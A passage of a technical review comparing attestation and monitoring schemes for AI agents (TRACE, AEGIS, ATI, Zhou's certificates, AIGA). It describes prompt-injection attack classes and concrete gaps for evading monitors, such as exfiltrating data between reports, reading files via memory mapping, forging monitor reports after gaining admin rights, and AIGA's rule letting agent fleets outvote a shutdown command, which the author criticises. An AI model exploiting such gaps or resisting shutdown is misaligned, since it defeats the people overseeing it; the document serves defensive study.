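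The documents are becoming more accurate. In June, the guide to Confidential MCP said that only the signed record ever leaves the TEE. That would make the gateway useless, because a permitted refund request has to reach the payment company. The current guide says that how the operator handles outgoing traffic determines what outsiders can read. It also uses version 0.2 of the record format, which added the separate entry for each call. Version 0.1 had only a hash and a count. Both the format and the gateway may still change in ways that break existing software.

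Responsibility for the technical work is less clear. The August announcements gave it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

Other developers have submitted rival formats to the IETF as individual drafts. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires a field for each action's outcome, which the entries in Confidential MCP lack. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a hash-linked log, a signature and a checking program into one file. This is convenient, but an auditor should use a separate copy of the checking program, because a dishonest operator could include one that approves everything. An operator who holds the signing key can also write a new log after the event and sign that. TRACE has an advantage here because it uses a key inside a TEE,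 but only when the operator has the hardware and turns it on.

### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? The record has a measurement of the TEE and a hash of the rules, and a manifest can add the agent's instructions and tools. For a model that runs on another company's servers, there is only a name and a version. Evidence about how the gateway's own software was built is still to come.
2. Did the check run? For a call that went through the gateway, the signed entry is good evidence that it did, and includes the decision. The reader also has to look at the mode, because in advisory mode a denial has no effect.
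3. Did every action pass through it? The record cannot settle this. It depends on who holds the credentials, which connections are open and whether the auditor has received all the records.
4. Are the rules right? Siddique states that attestation doesn't prove this. The hash does identify the exact rules that applied, so after a bad refund the shop can't claim that a stricter version was in force.
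5. Is the result acceptable? A £499 refund to a fraudster would pass every check. Khare, writing about a different recording tool, warns that a trace of activity does not prove "that a result should be accepted". Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a tool called AgentTrust (unrelated to TRACE) gives an agent artificial tasks and compares what it does with the abilities it has declared. This can expose an agent that does more than it admits, at least on the tasks that the testers thought to include.

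## AEGIS: attesting an agent's actions on a supercomputer

A TRACE record omits actions that bypass the gateway. An operating system monitor can record many of these actions because they still require system calls. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that reports an agent's actions every second and compares each report with what the agent's job permits. They call this behavioural attestation.

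Ordinary attestation does not cover behaviour. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that correctly attested code can still take an unauthorised sequence of actions. Researchers have been trying to solve this problem for more than twenty years.

### Earlier attempts

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a remote verifier wants to know whether a program follows a policy, while a hash only identifies the program. The verifier also needs a reference hash for every legitimate version of the program. If users can install any of ten patches independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such versions.

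Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine, a modified version of Java that runs a program and checks its behaviour on behalf of a distant party. They tested it on a file-sharing network in which computers could send false search results. The distant party supplied a small program that read each outgoing message and confirmed that the offered file existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the check. But the virtual machine and its libraries still needed ordinary attestation by hash, and they had no trusted hardware to anchor it. They had no general language for policies, so somebody had to write a new program for each policy.

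*PRIMA* (Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar, 2006) measures which programs can influence one another. Suppose a bank wants to trust the banking program on a customer's computer. Under ordinary measurement, the computer would fail if the customer had also run an unknown game, but would pass even if the banking program had taken in corrupt data from the network. PRIMA also measures the computer's access rules, so the bank can check that every input to the banking program comes from a trusted program or goes through a filter. This is more accurate, but the rule files exceeded a megabyte, developers have to change their applications to mark the filters, and the bank has to judge whether each filter works. The rules show only which data flows are possible, not which occurred.

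Kil (2008), in *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, checked whether programs kept certain properties while they ran. One property was that a function must return to the instruction after the one that called it, a rule that many attacks break. Kil's system paused the program at each system call, checked the properties and recorded any violation in the TPM before the call went ahead, so an attacker who then took over the kernel could not erase the record. The checks slowed programs by 8 per cent on average and raised no false alarms in the tests. But some properties had to be learned from examples of normal use, which took 13,000 training sessions for one small web server.

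All three projects lacked a reference value for good behaviour. A verifier can compare a hash with one known number, but somebody has to describe acceptable behaviour separately for each program. Sadeghi and Stüble also wanted to attest properties instead of particular software in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. Five years after Haldar's proposal, *Property based attestation and trusted computing* (Nagarajan, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2009) still listed the obstacles to practical use.

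The description is harder to write for agents in one respect, because the same agent may do a different task every day, but the task usually arrives as text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a computer can therefore work out the necessary permissions each time somebody assigns a task, which was never practical for human employees.

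### Valid credentials and bad instructions

A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, that research groups share. A scheduler, often Slurm, assigns jobs to nodes. When a researcher starts an agent there, it inherits her access to all her projects.

Li and colleagues focus on an agent that has genuine credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Passwords and file permissions do not stop it, because it has the same access as the researcher it works for. It also has to send text to its language model over an encrypted connection, which could also carry stolen data.

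Li and colleagues consider four classes of attack. In the first three, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through shared project files, temporary storage on a shared node, or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, several misled agents cooperate, and each agent's actions look harmless on their own. They assume that the attacker starts without administrator rights and has not compromised the scheduler or the verifier.

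### The four parts of AEGIS

The constraint manager keeps a profile of permitted behaviour for each job. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

A monitor on each node uses eBPF, the Linux facility that AgentKernel also uses, to record six kinds of system call: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending data and starting programs. Once a second, by default, the monitor signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to the central verifier. The bundle lists the files the agent opened and the amount of data it moved. It also contains a hash of the agent's process state, which is probably less useful, since Kil had already noted that hashing constantly changing data is ineffective.

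The verifier compares each bundle with the profile and gives one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical. It sends random challenges so that a node cannot delay its reports. It also combines reports from all the nodes, so it can raise an alert when one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set time. Checking either agent alone would miss this exchange.

The last part, the containment enforcer, acts through Slurm:

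- for a minor violation, it limits the job's processor time and memory;
- for a moderate one, it removes the job's access to shared storage;
- for a severe one, it suspends the job;
- for a critical one, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

### One profile and five actions

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare the genomes of several fish. She also works on a clinical study, and her account can read the folders of both projects. A profile for the fish job might look like this:

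| Limit | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Folders | read `/projects/fish/data`, write `/projects/fish/results` |
| Network | the language model's service |
| Tools | Python and one program that aligns genomes |
| Data budget | 50 MB sent out |
| Running time | six hours |
| Other agents | no sharing |

Five actions would fare as follows.

| Action | Under the profile | Does the researcher want it? |
|---|---|---|
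| Reads a fish genome | complies | yes |
| Opens a patient's file from the clinical study | violates the folder limit | no |
| Connects to an unknown server | violates the network limit | no |
| Starts a standard program to compress the results | violates the tool limit | yes |
| Writes a false result because a hidden instruction asks for it | complies | no |

The patient's file shows the advantage of a profile over ordinary permissions. Linux would let the agent open the file because the researcher's account may read it, but the fish job doesn't need it. The compression program causes a false alarm, which the researcher can prevent next time by adding the program to the list. She can't prevent the false result by changing the list, because the agent has to be able to write results.

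### The tests

Li and colleagues first ran the complete monitoring system on one 256-core server. They staged one attack from each class three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 attacks. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds for every class, mostly because they started each attack halfway through the one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. An attack that began just after a report would go undetected for nearly the whole interval.

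They then replayed the attacks in simulation, where they could switch off parts of AEGIS and compare it with their own versions of four other defences.

| Defence | Attack classes detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS, complete | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without known attack patterns | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with a minimal policy on file paths only | 0 of 4 |
| Monitoring the network for leaks | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing file access | 2 of 4 |
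| Strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
| Analysing each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

Li and colleagues report the first two rows as 100 and 75 per cent, each based on only four attacks. The difference comes from an optional layer, off by default, that searches tool outputs and messages for known patterns, or signatures, of hidden instructions. They criticise signatures elsewhere in the paper because attackers can disguise their text, so the detection this layer adds is the least likely of the four to work against a new attack.

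The AEGIS paper concludes that the declared constraints provide the main security boundary. The simulation supports this only weakly. Removing any one of four special checks (volume limits, sensitive files, links between agents and signatures) let one attack through, and removing all four let every attack through. On the real server, detection depended less on single checks. For example, rules about sensitive files and outgoing data caught the attack through a compromised tool.

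A strict sandbox stops two of the four attacks, while AEGIS detects all four, but only after they have begun.

To look for false alarms, Li and colleagues ran six ordinary workflows with 42 actions, including a job close to its data budget and two agents with permission to cooperate. AEGIS raised no alerts. This is encouraging, but by the reasoning applied to Mashin's random tests, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent of workflows, at 95 per cent confidence. *Tether* (2026), which also infers an agent's actions from system calls, reports false alarms on 2.3 to 5.0 per cent of runs whose actions it can model, while catching every violation in them. A test on six workflows could easily miss a rate like that.

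The monitoring adds fairly little overhead. In the simulation, the overhead grew from 1.1 per cent with 10 agents to 4.0 per cent with 500. A program that only read files ran 28 per cent slower on the real server, but few jobs are like that. Li and colleagues accept that a single central verifier may not suit a system with thousands of nodes.

### How much data can leave

AEGIS lets each action go ahead and reports it afterwards. The amount of data that an agent can send out before it is stopped is at most

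rate × (time until detection + time to stop the job)

Take a connection of one gigabit per second, which carries 125 megabytes each second. If the agent starts just after a report and the job stops immediately on detection, the amounts are:

| Reporting interval | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 12.5 MB |
| 1 second | 125 MB |
| 10 seconds | 1,250 MB |

At ten gigabits per second they would be ten times as large. The 50 MB budget does not prevent this, because the verifier does not learn that the agent has exceeded it until the next report. In the tests, the staged attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but their messages were small and did not test the capacity of the connection.

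Li and colleagues measured the time until detection but do not report how long containment took. Slurm normally sends a job a signal to finish, then a second signal that forces it to stop. *Job not ending with signals*, a support ticket from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, explains that each site can set the wait between the two signals. If a site chose 30 seconds, a program that ignored the first signal could send another 3.75 gigabytes. The site could avoid this by forcing the job to stop at once. That can fail if a process is stuck waiting for a network file system, but such a process is unlikely to be sending much data.

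The milder responses also have gaps. Limiting a job's processor time does little to stop it from sending a small file. On Linux, removing access to a folder does not normally close files that a program already has open. None of the four responses can retrieve data that has already left the site.

For a limit on folders or servers, refusing the action in advance would be safer than reporting it afterwards. Li and colleagues object to sandboxes because an agent needs files, tools and a network to do its work. But the profile already lists the files, tools and servers that the job needs, so the operating system could enforce that list before each call, as AgentKernel proposes. Li and colleagues do suggest such stronger enforcement for selected resources. A site can also withhold credentials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* notes that nobody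 can misuse a credential that the agent never received. Reports after the event would still be useful for patterns that no single call reveals, such as two agents passing data through a shared file.

### Harm within the profile

A hijacked agent can produce a false result without violating its profile. In the fish project, the agent reads permitted files, uses Python and writes to the permitted folder, so every report lists it as compliant, and other researchers may rely on the false result for years. This is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' claim that hijacked agents "inevitably produce" violations of their profiles.

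The data budget leaves a similar opening, since fifty megabytes of plain text is about 25,000 pages. The monitor can count the bytes sent to the model's service but cannot tell a normal question from a confidential draft, because the connection is encrypted. A smaller budget would reduce how much data could leak, but it would cause more false alarms in jobs that need long conversations with the model.

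Li and colleagues are right that an attacker cannot disguise a forbidden action as a permitted one just by rewording an instruction. This is an advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious text. The attacker can still search for a permitted action that does enough harm, and the number of such actions depends on how closely the profile fits the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile.

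### Profiles written by a language model

Writing a narrow profile for every job takes time, so users will be tempted to have a language model do it. The model then becomes part of the trusted computing base for the claim that the agent touched only what its task required. If the model mistakenly grants access to all of `/projects`, the verifier will correctly enforce a profile that is too broad.

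Language models do make such mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote access rules in a single attempt. Where the policy was supposed to forbid something, 62.5 per cent of the rules were wrong. In a typical error, the model turned a permission for "the assigned nurse" into one for every nurse. The 62.5 per cent figure is not an estimate for AEGIS, because the rules were in a different language from AEGIS profiles and the single attempt was the baseline that the paper's method was meant to improve on.

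Errors that make a profile too broad are also harder to notice than errors that make it too narrow. A profile that wrongly includes the clinical study will cause no trouble until an attacker uses that access, whereas one that omits the fish data will stop the job within seconds, and the researcher will correct it.

It also matters when the model writes the profile. If it does so from the researcher's request before the agent opens any files, instructions hidden in those files cannot affect the profile. That protection weakens if the model can extend the profile during the job. *Progent* (2025), a system in which a model writes and updates an agent's permissions, compared several ways of handling such changes. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when the system accepted every extension automatically than when it refused them all. In practice, Progent therefore requires explicit approval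 for extensions.

Li and colleagues recommend human review for high-security uses. A site could reduce the reviewer's work by writing one template for each project and, as in AgentKernel, allowing the model to remove permissions but not add them. The fish template would exclude the clinical study whatever the model wrote. The site would rely on the model only for finer limits within the project.

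### What protects the monitors

The signature on a bundle shows that somebody with the monitor's key produced it, but not that the genuine monitor was running on an unaltered kernel. To check that, a verifier would need the kind of hardware evidence described in the first section, and Li and colleagues describe no TPM or TEE beneath the monitors. They assume that the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler are trustworthy. Despite the paper's title, AEGIS therefore relies on the site's administrators instead of the evidence that remote attestation would supply.

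The assumption fails if an agent exploits a flaw like Copy Fail to become an administrator. The agent could then stop the monitor, but the verifier should notice when its challenges go unanswered. A more careful attacker would keep using the monitor's key and report that nothing had happened.

A site could add much of the missing protection with existing technology. Each node could measure its kernel and monitor at startup, and a TPM could release the signing key only if the measurements matched approved values. This would detect a monitor replaced before startup, but not a kernel compromised later. Kil's design handles the later attack better because it records a violation in the TPM before the suspicious call proceeds. AEGIS collects events for up to a second before signing them, which may give an attacker time to remove the evidence. Recording every violation immediately would remove most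 of that opportunity, but would add work to each call.

### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? AEGIS has no hardware evidence about its own monitors or the kernels beneath them. The profile's signature does identify the rules that applied to a job.
2. Did the check run? The signed reports, the random challenges and the verifier's hash-linked log are good evidence for the site's own staff, as long as the node is sound. A hospital that lent its data to the site would have to trust the site.
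3. Did every action pass through it? A monitor in the kernel can record the actions of code that goes around a gateway, which TRACE cannot. But Linux offers more ways to move data than the six calls cover. A program that maps a file into memory, for example, can read it without making the read calls that the monitor counts. The actions also take place before anyone checks them.
4. Are the rules right? AEGIS applies a profile consistently, but *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for checking agents' tools, cautions that consistent rules can still be wrong or incomplete. *Tether* uses a proof assistant to verify its policies against stated safety requirements. This can catch a rule that contradicts a requirement, but not a requirement that nobody wrote down.
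5. Is the result acceptable? The reports contain file names, destinations and amounts of data. They would be identical for a correct comparison of the fish genomes and a false one of the same size.

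## Attestation between organisations: who vouches, who checks and who decides

The staff of a supercomputing centre can rely on AEGIS because they run both the monitors and the verifier. Suppose the clinic's agent asks a pharmacy, a separate company, to dispense a controlled painkiller. The pharmacy did not choose the clinic's model, write its rules or set up its server. It can't take the drug back afterwards, so it has to decide whose evidence to accept before dispensing it.

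*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A clinic and a pharmacy with a contract are in the second setting, where neither can on its own impose controls on the other's agents.

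### Evidence about the prescription

A pharmacist checks that the doctor has a licence and that the drug is safe with the patient's other medicines, but doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents. The agent can plan freely, but it can't carry out a high-risk action itself. Independent services each confirm one fact and sign the answer. A hub that produces none of this evidence then applies fixed rules to the signed facts to decide whether the action is allowed.

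Salfeld-Nebgen works through a prescription. If the pharmacy ran the hub, it would go as follows.

1. The agent tells the hub that it wants to prescribe the painkiller. The hub returns a random intent identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts the health-record system, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks licences from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.
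3. Each service signs its answer together with the intent identifier and an expiry time.
4. The agent delivers the answers. The hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, and refuses if an answer is missing.
5. The hub applies its rule. The patient must be an adult, the interaction check clear and the licence valid. For a controlled drug, the licence must also cover that class of drug. If the patient came from another provider, the hub also needs a signed receipt for the release of the medical records.
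6. If every condition holds, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a permit for that action only. It logs the decision and the evidence.

The agent only delivers signed statements and has none of the signing keys, so even a hijacked agent cannot make a suspended licence appear valid. The pharmacy therefore needs no evidence about the agent's model or server. The design also covers facts that an ordinary guardrail lacks, because a tool call contains a drug's name and dose but not the current state of the doctor's licence.

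### What the signed answers leave out

In Salfeld-Nebgen's printed example, the interaction service signs two facts, that the check was clear and that the drug is controlled. The signed answer does not identify the drug, the dose or the patient, so a hijacked agent could declare that it wants to prescribe oxycodone, then ask the service about paracetamol under the same intent identifier. The service would return a genuine answer of "clear, not controlled", and the hub would skip checking the licence's class. To prevent this, each service could sign a hash of the full order, and the hub could compare it with a hash of the order it is about to carry out.

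Each service vouches for a different fact, so none can replace another. An attacker who steals one service's key can forge statements about the fact it covers. Any one service can also delay a legitimate request. If each is available 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three are available at once only about 97 per cent of the time.

Facts can also change after the check. If a licence check is valid for five minutes and the authorities suspend the doctor after two, the hub will accept the old answer for another three. A permit that the agent can use later needs its own expiry time. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that true facts can support a bad action, as when a doctor orders a legitimate drug for an illegitimate purpose. The design has a proof of concept, but Salfeld-Nebgen presents no tests against attackers.

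### Evidence about the agent

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) focuses on the agent that makes the request. In ATI, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which signs certificates for its agents. Partner organisations exchange their authorities' public keys, and there is no higher authority. ATI has five parts, called planes.

- Identity checks that the agent signed the request with its private key.
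- Trust checks that a partner's authority issued the certificate, for its own organisation only, and that the certificate is still valid.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions before the model runs.
- Policy applies fixed rules to each tool call.
- Accountability keeps a signed, hash-linked log.

Nguyen and Husain released software that lets the clinic's authority write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. With each request, the clinic's server must then send a signed report of what the agent is running, and the pharmacy compares the report with the token.

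The clinic supplies both sides of this comparison. A match is useful evidence that no intruder has swapped the model, as long as the intruder does not control the server. A match doesn't protect the pharmacy from a clinic that approved a reckless prompt, and the pharmacy can't read a prompt from its hash. ATI doesn't measure the server, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised server could send false reports. Hardware attestation would help, but they have not built it.

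### The simulated tests

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. They ran the attacks on two of the organisations, with five agent models and up to 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Caller without credentials | 20% | 100% |
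| Certificate from an unknown authority | 53% | 100% |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Nguyen and Husain inferred some results for three of the attacks from how the checks work. For the other 11, the average rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The success rate on ordinary tasks was almost the same without ATI (91 per cent) as with it (92 per cent). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

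The average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. ATI stopped eight of the 14 attacks every time, and the other six 63 per cent of the time on average. A real attacker would choose from those six, probably hidden instructions, where ATI made no difference. The agent models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind the best models of 2026. Newer models might refuse more attacks by themselves, but the fixed checks would work the same way.

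The tests also omitted the check that matters most to the pharmacy, attestation of the caller's agent. All eight organisations ran inside one program, and in the tested design the receiving organisation attests its own agent. The released software does check the caller's agent, but the attack results don't come from that software. The simulation also identified a tool by its module and function name, so a poisoned version that kept both names would apparently pass.

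In the tests, ATI's policy let organisations read each other's records but not change them, so it would block genuine prescriptions as well as fraudulent ones. A pharmacy that wants to accept genuine prescriptions needs conditions for approving them, and Salfeld-Nebgen's design provides a way to state and check those conditions. The two designs would work well together, with ATI establishing who is making a request and the independent services establishing whether it meets the conditions.

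### An identity that covers every tool

An agent can gain new abilities after it gets its certificate. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. The agent's key and certificate stay the same, so a partner that checks only those would not notice the change. Zhou sets three requirements.

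- G1, capability integrity: the agent's identity covers its model and every tool. Any change voids the credential until a person or organisation re-authorises it.
- G2, behavioural verifiability: others can verify that the agent ran the model it declared.
- G3, interaction auditability: tamper-evident records cover every interaction.

For G1, the certificate contains a hash of the list of tools, with their versions, code and permissions. The agent gets access only if

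H(tools now) = H(tools certified)

The hash doesn't cover conversations or memories, so ordinary use doesn't void the certificate. But as with Agent Manifest, somebody trustworthy has to report which tools the agent has now. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash. This is a serious gap for attestation between companies, because their agents often rely on services that other companies run.

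The clinic may also want to keep its list of tools private. In Zhou's second version, the agent proves that its certificate meets a condition without revealing the rest of the certificate. Verifying this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for the ordinary certificate.

G2 can use a TEE, or an auditor can run the declared model again on recorded inputs and compare the answers. If a substituted model passes 50 random checks, the same reasoning as for Mashin's random tests gives 99 per cent confidence that it would fail on at most about 9 per cent of similar inputs. However, a model's answers can also vary without any substitution. Zhou asked nine models the same questions repeatedly, with random variation turned down as far as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a model's own answers ranged from 0.987 for the most consistent model to 0.169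 for the least, while the similarity between different models' answers averaged 0.114. An auditor would struggle to distinguish a substitution from normal variation in the least consistent model.

### The cost of approving every change

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes less than 100 microseconds. Zhou calls the overhead negligible, and the computing time is, at most about a twentieth of a second a year. But G1 also requires a person or an organisation to authorise each change. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each one, reviewing a single agent's changes would take about 87 hours a year.

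Zhou suggests reducing the work with certificates that renew automatically and approvals that cover a range of versions. Such an approval saves time because nobody reviews each update, so a poisoned version 2.1 of a search tool would pass under an approval for version 2. A company could review every update only for tools that can spend money or change records. This is probably the best compromise for most companies, though a poisoned search tool could still mislead the agent that uses it.

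### Requests that pass through several agents

The request for the painkiller might pass from a hospital's agent to the clinic's agent and then to the pharmacy's agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that organisations rarely verify the trust relationships in such chains cryptographically or make clear who is accountable.

With Zhou's certificates, as in AgentKernel, an agent can't give a helper more access than it has itself. The certificates also cap the helper's rate of requests and allow fewer further delegations at each step.

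ATI's simulation checks less, attesting only the first agent that a request reaches. When the request moves on to another organisation, the only check on entry is whether that partner has been revoked. The policy rules still apply to every tool call, but an agent later in the chain could be running a different model or prompt without anyone noticing.

One unverifiable agent can undermine the evidence from every agent after it. Suppose the clinic's agent, in the middle of the chain, changes the dose from 5 milligrams to 50. The pharmacy's agent will process the wrong dose even if it is running exactly the approved software. Zhou proves that if one agent in a chain is unverifiable, nobody can trace any later output back to a legitimate start, even if every later agent is verifiable. The clinic's signature would show who sent the dose but not how the agent arrived at it.

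The pharmacy could solve this without verifying every agent. It could get the order directly from the health-record system, signed by the doctor, and have the interaction service check that order. A false dose from the middle of the chain would then not match the signed order. Zhou's own remedies for an unverifiable agent include human approval, a TEE and running the task twice.

### AIGA's regional authorities

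*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes placing an authority above both companies. Regional authorities would certify agents, approve their critical actions and shut them down if necessary. Each agent would run on a kernel that it can't modify. The kernel would intercept operations such as running code and opening network connections, and either apply a stored rule or refer the decision to the authority. The requirements would depend on the agent's risk tier.

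| Tier | Examples | Protection of the kernel | Approval of critical actions | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | chatbots | software attestation | audit only | daily |
| T1 | coding assistants | software attestation, audit | queued, 5 seconds | hourly |
| T2 | trading bots, vehicles | certified hardware or a TEE | queued, 1 second | every 5 minutes |
| T3 | critical infrastructure | several TEEs and a secure key store | agent waits, 0.1 seconds | continuous |
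| T4 | weapons | isolated machine, several parties | a human takes part | real time |

After each successful check-in, the agent receives a short-lived "liveness token", which the pharmacy could require with each request. Aylward's sample rules approve payments up to $1,000 automatically and refer larger ones to a review board. A hijacked T2 agent making one $1,000 payment a second could pay out $300,000 between check-ins, so the rule also needs a limit on the running total.

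Some of the protections are weaker than they appear. For T0 and T1, the kernel measures itself, so a doctored kernel could pass. For T3 and above, hardware can show which program produced a report on the agent's reasoning, but not that the report reflects how the agent reached its decision. It therefore can't prove that the report is honest, although Aylward claims it can.

The provision for overruling an authority is more worrying. If more than 75 per cent of a fleet of T3 or T4 agents vote to reject a validly signed command, such as one that would shut down a hospital, the fleet ignores it, restricts its own operations and alerts a human board. This is meant to guard against a captured authority, but it lets the most dangerous agents outvote the people authorised to shut them down. The agents may also share a model, so one flaw could make them all vote wrongly. The provision conflicts with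 Aylward's own principle that critical decisions remain with humans.

AIGA is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard. Aylward submitted it in January 2026, and the IETF's page lists no stream or responsible area director for it. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 30 July 2026. Unless Aylward has posted a revision, it has lapsed, like Aylward's 2025 version.

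### What governments have heard and what they require

*Securing the Agentic Future* summarises the Confidential Computing Consortium's answers to two government consultations. The consortium is a Linux Foundation project that promotes TEEs. It asked NIST, the US standards agency, to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", so that providers could show they are technically unable to read users' data. It also warned NIST that authentication is optional in MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. It asked the British government to standardise attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia.

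These requests come from a group with an interest in the answer, and they do not bind either government. The proposed assurance levels also concern data privacy, and a high rating would not show the pharmacy that the clinic's agent prescribes sensibly.

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence started a project on identity and authorisation for AI agents in 2026, which they see as a sign that US standards are coming. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token, which ATI's released software uses, defines a format for evidence but does not require anyone to present it.

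The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Zhou cites three of its articles as demands for traceability and conformity assessment. Article 12, for example, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which an operator can do without attestation hardware. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. A pharmacy that wants attestation from its partners now would do best to put it in the contract.

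### Who sets the expected values and who can revoke trust

| Design | Who decides what counts as approved | Who can withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen's hub | the hub's operator | the hub's operator |
| ATI | the caller's organisation, for its own agents | each partner, for itself |
| Zhou's certificates | the issuer of the certificate | the issuer |
| AIGA | a regional authority | a regional authority, or several for a whole fleet |

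Hardware attestation also makes every verifier depend on the chip maker. If a manufacturer revokes the keys for a family of processors, every verifier that follows the revocation will reject those machines, even if it has no objection to their owners. This is the right response to a stolen key. But a government could also order a manufacturer to stop vouching for machines in another country, and a hospital there might lose access to its foreign partners overnight.

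AIGA's upper tiers, like Apple's servers in Google's data centres, need evidence from two manufacturers, so each manufacturer has a veto. Accepting evidence from either one removes the veto, but a flaw in either then allows forged evidence to pass. The common report format that the consortium wants would make it easier to change suppliers but wouldn't increase their number.

Cloud providers and network operators would have similar power under AIGA. The authorities would publish a list of quarantined agents every 15 minutes, cloud providers would refuse to serve those agents, and network operators would block their traffic. An agent's operator could appeal to an independent board, but a wrongly listed agent might be cut off during the appeal. The scheme depends on companies cooperating and on supporting laws, and an Internet-Draft cannot require either.

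States may also disagree about which agents to approve. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the AI rules of the EU, the United States and China as fundamentally incompatible and some of their conflicts as impossible to reconcile. AIGA requires at least two regions to agree on high-risk approvals. This rule protects against a single captured authority, but where only two regions take part, either can block an agent for political reasons.

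ATI avoids a central authority by letting each organisation revoke its own partners. This requires more administration. Eight organisations that all deal with one another need 28 exchanges of keys, and a thousand would need 499,500. Each organisation also has to learn of a compromise before it can act. The tests covered only revoking a whole partner, which would cut off all of the clinic's agents because of a fault in one.

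The pharmacy can limit everyone else's power by treating outside evidence as an input to its own decision. It could normally require a valid attestation but let a pharmacist approve an urgent order by telephone if a manufacturer's revocation has disabled the clinic's server. An impostor could exploit that exception, so the pharmacist would need an independent way to confirm who is calling.

### The five questions

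1. Which code is loaded? ATI compares the model, tools and prompt with approved versions, and Zhou's certificates cover the model and tools. Without hardware evidence, the answer depends on an honest server. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub does not need to know which model the agent uses.
2. Did the check run? The pharmacy runs its own check, so it knows. An outside auditor can repeat a decision from the signed facts in the hub's log. ATI's log would reveal a changed entry, but not entries deleted from the end.
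3. Did every action pass through it? If the hub holds the only credentials for dispensing drugs, every order to this pharmacy goes through it. An agent that is refused here can still try another pharmacy, and only a record shared between pharmacies would reveal the attempts.
4. Are the rules right? Each organisation writes its own. A match with the clinic's reference values shows that the clinic approved the agent, not that the pharmacy should.
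5. Is the result acceptable? A valid licence and a clear interaction check do not show that the patient needs the painkiller. That still depends on the doctor's judgement, or on the agent's if the doctor signed without reading.
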